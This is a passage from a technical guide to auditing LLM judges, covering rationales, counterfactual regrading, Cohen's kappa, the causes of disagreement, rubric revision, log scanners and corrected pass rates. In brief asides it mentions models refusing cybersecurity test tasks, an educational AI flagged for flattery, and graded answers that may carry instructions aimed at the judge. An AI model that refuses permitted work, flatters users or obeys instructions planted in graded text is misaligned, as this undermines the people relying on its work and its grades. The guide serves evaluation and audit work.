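Rationales can also show where a rubric is unclear. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces comments on a Thai bar exam answer that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The first examiner gave minimal credit because the answer didn't name the decisive section of the law. The second treated that section as implicit. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 5.5 and pointed to the same missing section. These comments give an auditor reason to ask how many points an answer should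 lose for that omission, whether or not Claude's comment reflects how it arrived at 5.5.

Dropping rationales because of the label experiments would remove the checks above, and it might also make the grades worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent when told to give a verdict without explaining it first, although a few of the strongest stayed as consistent or improved slightly on hard comparisons. The best argument for dropping rationales is the real danger that a fluent explanation makes a biased grade look considered, and an auditor will tend to look no further.

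Under a clear rubric, a good rationale strongly supports a single grade, even if something else led the judge to it. If the rubric says that an answer with the right explanation passes, and the explanation the judge quotes is in the answer and correct, then the pass is right, even if the judge was really responding to the answer's length. Good rationales don't show that the overall score is fair, however. A judge could find a genuine fault in every answer it fails and overlook the same fault in longer answers. Each fail would be justified, but the pass rate would still favour systems that write longer answers.

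No rationale, then, can prove that the factor it names decided the grade. For that, the auditor has to experiment.

### Changing one feature and regrading

In this test, an auditor changes only one feature of the answer, has the judge grade both versions, and compares the grades. The auditor doesn't need to trust anything the judge wrote.

Suppose another question in the invented evaluation is why ice floats. The reference answer is that water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. The system's answer is "I think it's because water expands when it freezes, which makes ice less dense than liquid water." The judge fails it, and its rationale is that the answer doesn't describe the structure of ice. The rubric doesn't require that, and the auditor suspects that the judge is really penalising "I think".

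The auditor writes three variants and sends each version to the judge 20 times, because a single changed grade could be chance. The model snapshot, template and settings match the original record, and the local cache is off. The invented results are:

| Version | Change | Passes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2 |
| Hedge replaced | "This happens because" instead of "I think it's because" | 18 |
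| Structure added | Original plus a correct clause about the open structure of ice | 3 |
| Neutral change | "turns to ice" instead of "freezes" | 2 |

Replacing the hedge turned a likely fail into a likely pass. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons. Adding what the rationale described as missing made almost no difference, so the rationale identified the wrong factor. The neutral change shows that the judge wasn't reacting to just any edit.

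This result covers only one answer. To test whether the judge penalises hedging in general, the auditor would make the same replacement in, say, 100 hedged answers and count the changes in each direction. If 12 fails became passes and 2 passes became fails, the pass rate would rise by 10 percentage points, but 14 grades would have changed. *Inside the Unfair Judge* suggests other features to test, such as slightly greater length, an added academic citation or a few scholarly terms.

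An edit meant to change one feature can change another. Deleting "I think it's because", for example, would also have shortened the answer, so the variant above replaces it with a phrase of similar length. When a language model makes the edits, as in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, someone should check that they preserve the answer's meaning.

A grade that doesn't change is also harder to interpret than one that does. If an answer both contradicts the reference answer and contains a serious factual error, correcting only one of these faults still leaves it a fail, even though each is a good reason to fail it. Arunkumar found this pattern in denied requests. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that named at least one true reason in full, the person would still have been denied after acting on everything the explanation cited. When one change has no effect, the auditor should try changing the suspected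 features together before ruling any of them out.

### Grades per criterion, with quotations

Running 80 judge calls for one item is practical for a few disputed grades but not for all 1,000. Evaluators can make the rest easier to check by asking for a separate verdict on each criterion, with a quotation from the answer where one is possible. For the Moon answer, the judge might return:

```
[
  {"criterion": "gives the reference explanation",
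   "verdict": "yes",
   "quote": "one full turn takes about 27 days, the same as one trip round the Earth"},
  {"criterion": "contradicts the reference answer",
   "verdict": "no",  "quote": null},
  {"criterion": "adds a serious factual error",
   "verdict": "no",  "quote": null}
]
```

The evaluators' code, rather than the judge, then passes an answer if the three verdicts are yes, no and no. This removes one gap between reasons and grade, because anyone can read the rule that turns the verdicts into the overall grade, but it is still unknown what produced each verdict.

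A program can check whether each quotation in the judge's reasoning appears in the text the judge received, ignoring differences in spacing, and flag any that doesn't. A person still has to decide whether the quotation supports the verdict. If the judge says the answer omits something, the auditor has to read the whole answer, because no quotation can show that something is absent. Giving that job to a second model is risky. *C2-Faith* (2026) found that LLM judges systematically overestimate the completeness of reasoning that has missing steps.

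Asking about each criterion in a separate call may also give better verdicts. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 65 transcripts, and a judge that scored one characteristic per call agreed with the labels better than one that scored them all together. They kept the joint call for one overall score, because that score was meant to summarise the individual scores in the same response.

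## Finding out why the judge and human graders disagree

Reading rationales can expose individual mistakes, but not how often the judge is wrong. To estimate that, evaluators compare the judge's grades with human labels, which are grades that people give to the same answers under the same rubric. When the two differ, evaluators can often find the reason in the judge record, and it isn't always a mistake by the judge.

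### Drawing the sample and grading it

In the invented evaluation, the evaluators draw 200 of the 970 readable grades at random. If they picked suspicious-looking grades instead, they would find more errors but couldn't tell how common errors are in the rest. They can sample a rare group more heavily, such as very long answers, as long as they weight the results to correct for it.

The people grading the sample shouldn't see the judge's grade or rationale, because a fluent explanation could sway them. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) advises that graders also not know what result the researchers expect, and that researchers who check their own tools see the items in random order.

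It also matters which text the human graders read. Here they read the full answer from the task log. If they had read the judge's rendered prompt instead, and code had cut the explanation off the end of an answer, they would have given the same failing grade as the judge, even though the full answer didn't deserve it. Giving people and the judge identical text makes sense when the question is only whether they apply the rubric in the same way.

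Each human label needs its own record with the item identifier, the grader, the date, the rubric version, the grade and a one-line reason. Without the reason, nobody can tell whether a grader misread the answer or interpreted the rubric differently.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The 200 pairs of grades come out like this:

| | Human pass | Human fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge pass | 112 | 20 | 132 |
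| Judge fail | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The judge and the human graders gave the same grade to 112 + 60 = 172 answers, so their agreement is 86%.

Some of that agreement would occur even if the judge ignored the answers. The judge passes 66% of the sample and the human graders pass 60%. If the two sets of grades had nothing to do with each other, both would still pass an answer 39.6% of the time (0.66 × 0.60) and both would fail it 13.6% of the time (0.34 × 0.40). Chance alone would therefore produce 53.2% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two graders cover:

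kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.86 − 0.532) ÷ (1 − 0.532) = 0.70

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Kappa is lower than the 86% raw agreement here because it counts only agreement beyond the 53.2% expected by chance. This makes it good for identifying useless judges. A judge that passed everything would agree with the human graders on 60% of this sample but have a kappa of 0.

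Kappa also depends on how common passes are, so evaluators shouldn't compare it between evaluations with very different pass rates. If nearly all the answers were good, and the four cells of the table held 168, 14, 14 and 4, agreement would still be 86%, but kappa would fall to 0.15.

Agreement and kappa don't show whether the judge is more lenient or stricter than people. In the sample, the judge passes 20 answers that people fail and fails 8 that people pass, so its pass rate is six percentage points higher than theirs. If the 28 disagreements had split 14 and 14, agreement would still be 86% and kappa would still be 0.70, but the two pass rates would be equal. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole table, although it doesn't show who was right or what went wrong.

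### How uncertain kappa is on a small sample

A different 200 answers would have given a slightly different kappa. A common approximation for its standard error, which measures how much it varies from sample to sample, is:

standard error ≈ √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) ÷ sample size) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the invented sample this gives 0.052, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side of the estimate. Smaller samples with the same agreement and the same pass rates would give much wider intervals:

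| Answers graded by people | Kappa | Approximate 95% interval | Disagreements to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.44 to 0.97 | About 4 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.47 to 0.93 | About 6 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 28 |

A result from 30 or 40 answers could come from either a mediocre judge or an excellent one. The approximation is also rough at that sample size.

Some published papers use samples this small. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) compared 40 of GPT-5's judgments of answers about Swiss companies with human ones and found a kappa of 0.702. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate from 1 to 5 how easily a reader could check a model's reasoning. One person rated 30 of the same texts without knowing which version of the model had written each, and kappa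 was 0.76.

Both papers use quadratic weighted kappa, a version for graded scales that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. The intervals above don't apply exactly to this version, whose uncertainty has to be calculated separately. Still, a kappa of 0.76 on 30 texts and one of 0.702 on 40 are weak grounds for concluding that one judge is better than the other. Capozzi and Helbing use their judge's scores only to compare systems, which is about as much as such a check can support. Allouah and colleagues also report that the judge rated the texts 0.13 points higher than the person on average, which is useful because kappa doesn't show whether a judge scores too high or too low.

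Small samples are even worse for finding causes. If a fault affects one grade in a hundred, a random sample of 40 grades will miss it about two times in three.

### Opening the record of every disagreement

The evaluators now open the judge record for each of the 28 disagreements, starting with the faults that are quickest to check. They check whether the stored grade matches what the judge wrote and whether the answer in the prompt matches the one in the task log. If both match, they check whether the rubric settles the case. If it does, they check whether the judge or the human grader failed to follow it. When a record has several faults, they count only the one that came first in the grading process, since a wrong grade isn't the judge's error if the judge never received the correct text.

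| Cause | Only judge passed | Only human passed | Total | What reveals it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge received a cut-off answer | 2 | 5 | 7 | Rendered prompt, truncation marker, task log | Raise the length limit and grade again |
| Rubric is silent | 5 | 1 | 6 | Rubric in the rendered prompt, both graders' reasons | Add a rule and grade again |
| Judge misapplied a clear rule | 8 | 1 | 9 | Rendered prompt and raw output | Change the prompt or the judge, then test |
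| Parser took the wrong grade | 2 | 0 | 2 | Raw output, stored grade, parser version | Fix the parser and rerun it on stored outputs |
| Human grader erred | 3 | 1 | 4 | Task log and the grader's reason | Correct the label and keep the old one |

**Cut-off answers.** In five of these seven cases, the cut removed the explanation, and the judge failed what was left. In the other two, it removed a serious error near the end, and the judge passed an answer that the human grader failed. Rewording the judge's instructions would not help. A script can use the truncation marker to find every shortened answer among the 970, including those where the judge and the human grader agreed.

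The judge and a human grader can disagree because the rubric is unclear. For example, a rubric might fail any answer with a "serious factual error" without defining "serious". One answer explains correctly why the sky is blue but gives a wrong figure for the speed of light. The judge doesn't count the error as serious, but the human grader does. Nothing in the record shows that either of them broke the rubric, which is the sign that the rubric is the problem. The people responsible for the evaluation have to decide what it should measure, and adopting the judge's reading just because it would raise agreement is a bad way to decide.

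**A misapplied rule.** Another answer says that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun then, and adds that its axis is tilted. The judge passed it for mentioning the tilt, although the rubric clearly states that an answer contradicting the reference fails. The prompt was complete, including this rule, and the parser worked.

A judge may identify a fault in an answer without lowering the grade for it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, GPT-5.4 Mini repeatedly noted that a law candidate's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, but still put the answer in the category for good reasoning because the conclusion was correct.

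Clearer wording won't always fix a disagreement. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sampled 1,000 health conversations, each with a model's reply, and had a language model rewrite each grading criterion to mean the opposite. The conversations and replies stayed the same, so a judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of the pairs labelled Gemma and 32.2% of those labelled LLaMA. Some rewritten criteria may have been faulty, since the paper describes only a qualitative manual check, but that is unlikely to explain such low rates. If a judge behaves like this, replacing it is probably the better remedy. With a stronger judge, it's worth first trying a separate verdict for each criterion or a worked example in the prompt.

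The judge ended one response with "GRADE: PASS would be too generous, so FAIL", and the parser recorded a pass because it read the word after the colon. The other parser fault also turned a fail into a pass. Two faults in 200 cases suggest about ten in the whole log, but the evaluators can count them directly by running a corrected parser on all the raw outputs, without calling the judge again.

In four cases the human grader had made a mistake, either overlooking a sentence or misreading a figure. The person reviewing the disagreement has already seen the judge's rationale and may be too easily convinced by it, so another grader who has seen neither grade should decide whether the human grader's label was wrong.

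Correcting the four labels would raise agreement from 172 to 176 out of 200, or 88%. The evaluators shouldn't publish that as the judge's agreement, because they looked for human errors only among the disagreements, where a correction can raise agreement but not lower it. The judge and the human grader may both have misgraded some of the 172 answers they agreed on, perhaps because the reference answer was wrong. Checking the records of about 30 agreements as well would help find such cases.

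Only 9 of the 28 disagreements are clear cases of the judge misapplying the rubric, so an evaluator who saw the 86% and simply switched to a better judge would not have addressed most of the causes. The counts are small, though, and each cause's true share of the whole sample could easily differ by several percentage points. A graded text may also contain instructions aimed at the judge, so a surprising pass is a reason to read the answer itself.

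### When expert graders disagree

The sorting above assumes that a competent person can say what the right grade was. The Thai bar exam study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues is a good test of that assumption. Three examiners and 26 LLM judges scored the same 15 answers from 0 to 10. All of them had the same question, official grading rules, reference answer and candidate's answer, and the examiners didn't see each other's scores.

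The answer described earlier, which the examiners scored 1, 7 and 8, reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Three of the judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, also identified the omission and gave the answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The official rules give a correct conclusion 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, but they don't specify which category applies when a decisive section is missing. They therefore allow both the strict examiner's reading and the other two examiners' lenient reading.

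Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with more than two graders. On the ten answers to the other two questions, the examiners' alpha and the three judges' alpha were both 0.75. On the five answers to this question, the examiners' alpha was −0.34, which is worse than chance, while the judges' was 0.68. Nearly all of the disagreement behind the examiners' low alpha came from three answers with the same omission, so the examiners weren't generally inconsistent.

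Across all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners (95% interval −0.09 to 0.71) and 0.77 for the three judges (95% interval 0.54 to 0.91). The sample is too small for these figures to establish much.

None of the 26 judges consistently took the strict reading. The study places 22 of them in or near the lenient examiners' range, 3 in the middle and 1 close to the strict examiner. "Near" is broad here. It includes average scores as low as 5, and the three judges' scores on the answer above are below those of both lenient examiners. The lack of a consistently strict judge is still clear, and it matters when choosing a judge. Evaluators who pick the judge that agrees best with the average of a human panel will also tend to pick the majority's reading wherever the rules are silent. Agreement among several judges doesn't rule this out, because they may all share that reading.

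In the invented evaluation, a second person should therefore grade at least part of the sample independently. If two people agree on only 88% of answers, demanding 95% agreement from the judge makes little sense. When the two disagree, the evaluators should keep both labels and look for a gap in the rubric before taking a majority vote, which would hide the gap.

### Graders whose criteria change as they work

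A single grader can also apply different standards at the start and end of a sample. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed this among nine people who built software on language models. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests grading criteria, writes automatic checks, and compares those checks with the user's own grades. Most worked on the same task, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo listed well-known people and organisations mentioned in tweets.

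Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade outputs to work out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the result criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

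The study was small, the sessions were short, and the participants were inventing criteria rather than applying a finished rubric, so drift is probably weaker among trained graders with written rules. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would eliminate the drift, because the criteria changed in response to the outputs. They compare this to how teachers adjust a marking scheme as they see common errors and then regrade earlier work.

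The models in that study are long out of date, but its finding about people is still used. *RubricCraft* (2026), a paper on building rubrics, names EvalGen as its closest precedent and treats a criterion that doesn't discriminate as a defect. Other recent work tests whether a changed rubric is better, a question the 2024 study left largely open.

For the 200 labels, drift would look like judge error. If the human grader became more lenient halfway through, the judge would seem too lenient in the first half and too strict in the second. A few precautions help:

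- Before the real grading, the graders try the rubric on about 20 answers outside the sample and settle the obvious gaps. One of the nine participants suggested the same number.
- At the end, they grade 20 of their earliest answers again without seeing their first grades.
- If the rubric changes partway through, they regrade everything they graded under the old version.

### Answers with more than one defensible grade

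Sometimes a careful grader would accept either grade. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of asking for a grade: forced choice, where the grader has to pick one option, and a response set, where the grader marks every reasonable option. A pass-or-fail question has two options but three possible response sets (pass, fail, or either). The paper calls such a task underspecified, because a single grade can't show that the grader would have accepted both.

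They describe what happens to a group's opinions with a short formula:

forced-choice grades = F × E × θ

Here θ is the share of graders who would endorse each response set if they worked carefully, E describes how often they make mistakes, and F describes which option they pick when they find more than one acceptable.

Suppose graders never give a grade by mistake, and that for some answer 30% of people would accept only a pass, 20% only a fail, and 50% either. If four in five of the people who would accept either choose a pass, 70% of the human grades are passes. Now suppose that a judge, run many times on the same answer, has the same split but chooses a pass only one time in five when it would accept either. Then 40% of its grades are passes. When each must give a single grade, the pass rates differ by 30 percentage points although the split is identical.

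This can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. In the first version of the paper, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed as much as 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. The formula assumes that all graders make mistakes at the same rate and choose between acceptable options in the same way, which real graders probably don't.

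The remedy takes little work if the evaluators ask graders to mark every defensible grade only for the six answers that the invented rubric doesn't cover. If a grader would accept either grade for four of the six, the judge made no error on those four, and the evaluators can report them separately. Offering this option for every item would let graders choose "either" to avoid hard decisions. If they chose it for a third of the answers, the rubric would need rewriting.

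### Revising the judge prompt

Once the evaluators have fixed the cut-off answers and the parser, they can work on the prompt. They risk tuning it to the 28 known disagreements and then reporting the improvement on those same cases. A judge given 28 special rules, one for each disagreement, would match the human graders on the whole sample but might do worse on other answers.

To avoid this, the evaluators randomly split the 200 labels in half before anyone rewrites anything. They use one half for development, reading the disagreements and trying as many versions of the prompt as they like. The other half is for testing, and the person revising the prompt doesn't look at it. When a version seems finished, the evaluators run the old and new prompts on the test answers with the same judge and settings. If a new rule changes what counts as a pass, people must regrade the affected answers in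 both halves before this comparison, again without seeing the judge's grades.

Here is an invented result:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 100 development answers | 86% | 94% |
| Agreement on the 100 test answers | 86% | 89% |

The number to report is 89%, though even that gain is uncertain. Suppose the new prompt removed five disagreements from the test half and created two. If the two prompts were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. With 100 test answers, the evaluators can detect a much worse prompt, but they can't confirm a small improvement. They may still adopt the new rule because it better describes what they want to measure. If they revise the prompt again and rerun the test, the test half becomes development data, and they need fresh labels.

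After changing a criterion, evaluators should check more than whether the judge agrees with the human graders. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives a language model instructions for reviewing such changes, including two rules that are sensible for people too: a changed verdict alone doesn't prove that a repair works, and reviewers should reject a change that excludes valid answers. Suppose the evaluators respond to the answer about summer by adding the criterion "the answer must not mention the distance to the Sun". The judge would now fail that answer, but it would also fail a good one that explains why distance isn't the cause.

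*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a similar repair to judges that monitor an educational AI system. One rule flagged flattery whenever a short stretch of text contained three or more phrases of praise. The revised rubric replaced the count with a category and required the case to be unambiguous. The researchers measured how often each judge raised an alarm on a benchmark and how many clearly bad cases it caught, which guards against reducing false alarms by making a judge miss real problems. But they also replaced a single judge with a panel, so their comparison can't show how much of the change came from the new wording.

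*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gives good reasons to be careful about letting a language model revise the rubric. When a model repeatedly reviewed its own rubric, the rubric drifted towards that model's own standard, and the generated checks required content that the task did not. If an answer must pass every check, adding three independent checks, each of which correct answers meet 95% of the time, would leave only 86% of correct answers passing (0.95³). Keeping the number of checks fixed didn't stop the drift. The only safe kind of revision was deleting checks without adding or rewriting any.

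*Rubrics Carry the Standard* also tested ways to approve or reject rubric revisions. A regression test on human-labelled data wasn't enough alone. Combined with the other safeguards, it kept 9 of 10 drifting series of revisions within five points of their starting quality in settings held out from development. For a team with 200 labels, a simpler policy is to let a model suggest wording and have a person decide whether each new requirement belongs in the rubric.

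### Using a model to search the log

The random sample suggests that the judge misapplied a clear rule in about 44 of its 970 grades (4.5%). Most of these are among the 770 records that nobody has opened. A second language model can read the whole log and flag suspect grades. Dubois and colleagues call any automated method for finding patterns in logs a scanner. A scanner can be a simple text search, or it can be another LLM judge with its own prompt and rubric.

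Dubois and colleagues show how to build a transcript scanner with an example from cybersecurity tests. They suspected that some models had scored badly by refusing the tasks. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others with different wording. The researchers then wrote a model-based scanner with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first the scanner sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of classifying the transcript, so they made its instructions clearer.

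The researchers report an F1 score of 0.998 for telling refusals from non-refusals on 400 samples that a researcher had labelled. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that are flagged. The score is impressive, but they name GPT-5 as the scanner's model and then credit the score to Sonnet 4. They also revised one category after reviewing the results and compared the new version with the same labels, so the second comparison wasn't an independent test. Explicit refusals are also much easier to recognise than subtle misuses of a rubric.

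For the invented judge log, the scanner gets the rubric, the full answer and the judge's raw output, and has to quote the rule that the judge broke and the relevant part of the answer. The quotations matter because scanners sometimes claim that a transcript contains something it doesn't. Suppose the scanner flags 50 of the 970 grades. The evaluators mix these with 100 randomly chosen unflagged grades and have people check all 150 without knowing which ones the scanner flagged:

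| | Grades in the log | Checked by people | Real misapplications found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 920 | 100 | 2 |

The scanner's precision is 60%, so an evaluator who automatically changed all 50 flagged grades would have made 20 correct ones wrong. Two real cases among 100 unflagged grades suggest about 18 among all 920, and so a recall of about 62%. That estimate is very rough, because the 95% interval for the number of missed cases runs from about 2 to 65. If people had checked only the flagged grades, they would have known nothing about the cases the scanner missed. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling unflagged cases for this reason. They also recommend repeating the whole validation whenever the scanner's model changes.

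A scanner may also miss the same errors as the judge, especially if both use models from the same family. Those errors will appear in neither the scanner's flags nor the judge's rationale, so only people reading unflagged grades can find them.

The scanner should search both failing and passing grades, because correcting only one kind would push the pass rate in one direction, just as selective retries do.

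## Regrading from the log and correcting a result

Once evaluators have found faults in the grading, they need to know how much those faults changed the published score. They can often find out by regrading, which means producing new grades from stored outputs without rerunning the evaluated system. The answers stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the grading.

### Four ways to regrade

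Evaluators can regrade from the judge's stored response, the prompt that produced it, or the system's answer. All four operations below also need the item identifier.

| Operation | What it tests | What it needs from the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the stored raw outputs again | Whether code misread the judge | Raw output, stored grade, parser version |
| Send the stored prompts to the same judge | Whether the judge repeats its grades | Rendered prompt, stored grade, model snapshot, provider, settings |
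| Send the stored prompts to another judge | How much the score depends on the choice of judge | Rendered prompt, stored grade |
| Grade the stored answers under a new rubric | How much the score depends on the criteria | Question, reference answer, full answer |

Parsing again takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, so it makes sense to do it first. In the invented evaluation, the parser had recorded two of the judge's fails as passes among the 200 checked grades. Suppose a corrected parser, run on all the raw outputs, changes 11 grades from pass to fail. The published pass rate then falls from 64.0% to 62.9%, with no new judge calls.

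To test whether the judge repeats its grades, evaluators should resend the stored prompts rather than rebuild them from the template, because a change in the code could look like inconsistency in the judge. They should also turn off the local cache. If a different judge disagrees with the first on the same prompts, evaluators still need human labels to decide which one is right.

A new rubric requires new prompts, since the old ones contain the old rubric. It also changes what the evaluation measures, so the evaluators should publish the result as a new version of the evaluation, not as a correction. People have to regrade any labelled answers that the new rubric affects.

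Inspect supports most of this. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command, `inspect score`, that applies the original scorer or a different one to a stored log, and a Python function that can do the same with several judge models in turn. If the scorer is an LLM judge, rescoring calls the judge again, so evaluators who only want to fix a parser will probably need a short script that reads the judge's old responses from the log. Inspect's command also reruns the code that builds the prompts, so it's worth comparing the new prompts with the stored ones before attributing a changed grade to the judge.

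### Why the same prompt can get a different grade

Identical prompts can get different responses even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable next token, because the probabilities can change slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the additions.

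Such tiny differences usually have no effect, but they can change which grade is more likely when PASS and FAIL are almost equally probable. A judge that writes a rationale first has many more chances to diverge, because one different word near the start can lead to a different explanation and then a different grade.

How often this happens varies widely. The open judges that Afrin and Shihab ran themselves repeated every score, but in the test described earlier, GPT-5.1 Chat sometimes refused and sometimes answered the same request. Evaluators therefore have to measure it for their own judge and prompts.

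Suppose the evaluators send all 970 prompts that got a readable grade to the same judge again, and 28 passes become fails while 24 fails become passes. The pass rate among graded answers falls only from 66.0% to 65.6%, but 52 grades (5.4%) have changed. The evaluators can still rely on the average, but they shouldn't rely on any one of those 52 grades. If someone disputes one, they should say that the judge could have given either grade.

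Repeating the calls and averaging the grades reduces this noise, but it doesn't remove bias. If the judge is too lenient by six percentage points on average, ten runs will give a more precise estimate of a pass rate that is six points too high.

### Did the system improve, or did the judge become more lenient?

Evaluators often update the judge at about the same time as the system under test. Suppose a new version of the system answers the same 1,000 questions, a new judge grades the answers, and the pass rate rises from 64.0% to 70.0%. Readers can't tell from the published scores alone how much of the rise came from the system.

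To find out, the evaluators have the new judge grade the old answers. If the old judge is still available, they can also have it grade the new ones. The figures below are invented, and missing grades are counted as fails.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old system's answers | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| New system's answers | 66.0% | 70.0% |

The new judge's pass rate on the old answers is 4.5 points higher than the old judge's. Under the new judge, the new system's pass rate is only 1.5 points higher than the old system's, so most of the apparent progress came from the change of judge. Comparing the systems under the old judge, and the judges on the new answers, gives 2.0 points for the system and 4.0 for the judge. These figures differ slightly from the first pair because the new judge's extra leniency isn't quite the same for both systems. A large difference would be a reason to look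 for answers that the two judges treat differently.

The 1.5-point difference could also be due to chance. Suppose that, under the new judge, 75 questions went from fail to pass with the new system and 60 went from pass to fail. The standard error of the difference is about √(75 + 60) ÷ 1,000, or 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 3.8 points, so the new system may not be better.

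The table doesn't show which judge is more accurate. The 200 human labels can help, because they apply to the old answers regardless of which judge graded them. The evaluators can compare the labels with the new judge's grades without any new labeling.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, had to separate two changes in a similar way. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model would be expected to complete half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5's estimate rises from 138 to 214 minutes. The model was the same, but METR had enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, corrected some of them and moved to different evaluation software.

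To isolate the effect of the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. With the new software, Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78 and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. METR concluded that most of the revisions came from the new tasks and random noise, and a relatively small part from the software. That conclusion seems reasonable, but the comparison contains noise because METR had to run the agents again. Evaluators who regrade stored answers avoid the noise from rerunning.

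### What a retired judge takes with it

The comparison above used the old judge to grade new answers. Once the provider withdraws that judge, evaluators can't fill in this cell of the table. They can still parse the old judge's responses again and have a new judge grade the old answers, but they can no longer measure how often the old judge contradicted itself, or edit an answer to find out why that judge failed it.

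The same thing happens to the models under test. In January 2026, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates, partly because some were no longer publicly available. It had measured GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview on the new tasks before those models were deprecated, but only with the old software. Judge models can be retired too, as GPT-4o was.

When a provider announces a retirement date for the old judge, evaluators should use the remaining time to send it a sample of the stored prompts again, to measure its repeatability. They should also use that time to have both the old judge and its replacement grade the newest system's answers. A few hundred items are enough to reveal a shift of several points.

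An open-weight judge is safer here because the evaluators can keep a copy of the weights. With a commercial judge, the stored responses are the best substitute. Afrin and Shihab used Sonnet 4.5 through Amazon Bedrock alongside their open judges, and they released its raw calls for all 320 items. Other researchers will be able to check how the code parsed those responses even after the model is no longer available.

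### Correcting the pass rate with human labels

Regrading with a better parser or a different judge still leaves the question of what the pass rate would have been if people had graded everything. The 200 human labels can answer it approximately. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. For every answer,

human grade = judge's grade − (judge's grade − human grade)

Averaging both sides over all 970 graded answers gives

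human pass rate = judge's pass rate − average gap

The evaluators know the judge's exact pass rate on the 970 answers, which is 640 ÷ 970, or 66.0%, but they have to estimate the average gap from the random sample. The 20 answers that only the judge passed have a gap of +1 each, the 8 that only people passed have a gap of −1 each, and the other 172 have a gap of zero. The average gap is (20 − 8) ÷ 200, or 6.0 points, so the corrected pass rate is 66.0% − 6.0 points = 60.0%.

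All the uncertainty comes from the gap:

standard error = √((28 ÷ 200 − 0.06²) ÷ 200) = 0.026

The 95% interval is therefore about plus or minus 5.1 points, from 54.9% to 65.1%. The human labels alone give the same 60.0% but an interval of plus or minus 6.8 points. People would have had to grade about 350 answers to get the interval down to 5.1 points without the judge. The judge's grades are biased, but they still carry information about the 770 answers nobody checked.

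The two estimates agree here only because the judge passed 66% of both the sample and the full set. If the sample had happened to contain more good answers, the judge might have passed 70% of it and people 64%. The labels alone would then give an estimate of 64%, but the gap would still be 6 points, so the difference estimate would still be 60.0%.

The 5.1-point figure is a simple approximation. For these 970 answers alone, the interval shrinks to about 4.6 points, because people have already graded a fifth of them. If the 970 questions represent a much larger pool of similar questions, the interval grows to about 5.5 points.

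#### Two related methods

Survey statisticians have long used difference estimates of this kind. Prediction-powered inference is a general method built on the same idea. It combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels, and it works for other quantities too, such as the slope of a regression line. One version gives the judge a weight w:

corrected rate = human rate in sample + w × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample)

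With w = 1 this is the difference estimate, and with w = 0 it uses the labels alone. The best weight for the invented sample is about 0.73, which narrows the interval to 4.8 points. The weight helps most when the judge is poor, because the judge's grades would otherwise make the estimate worse than one based on the labels alone.

Another approach uses the judge's two success rates. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes (112 of 120, or 0.933), and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails (60 of 80, or 0.75), with people deciding what counts as good. If p is the true pass rate, the judge passes most of the good answers and some of the bad ones:

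judge's pass rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

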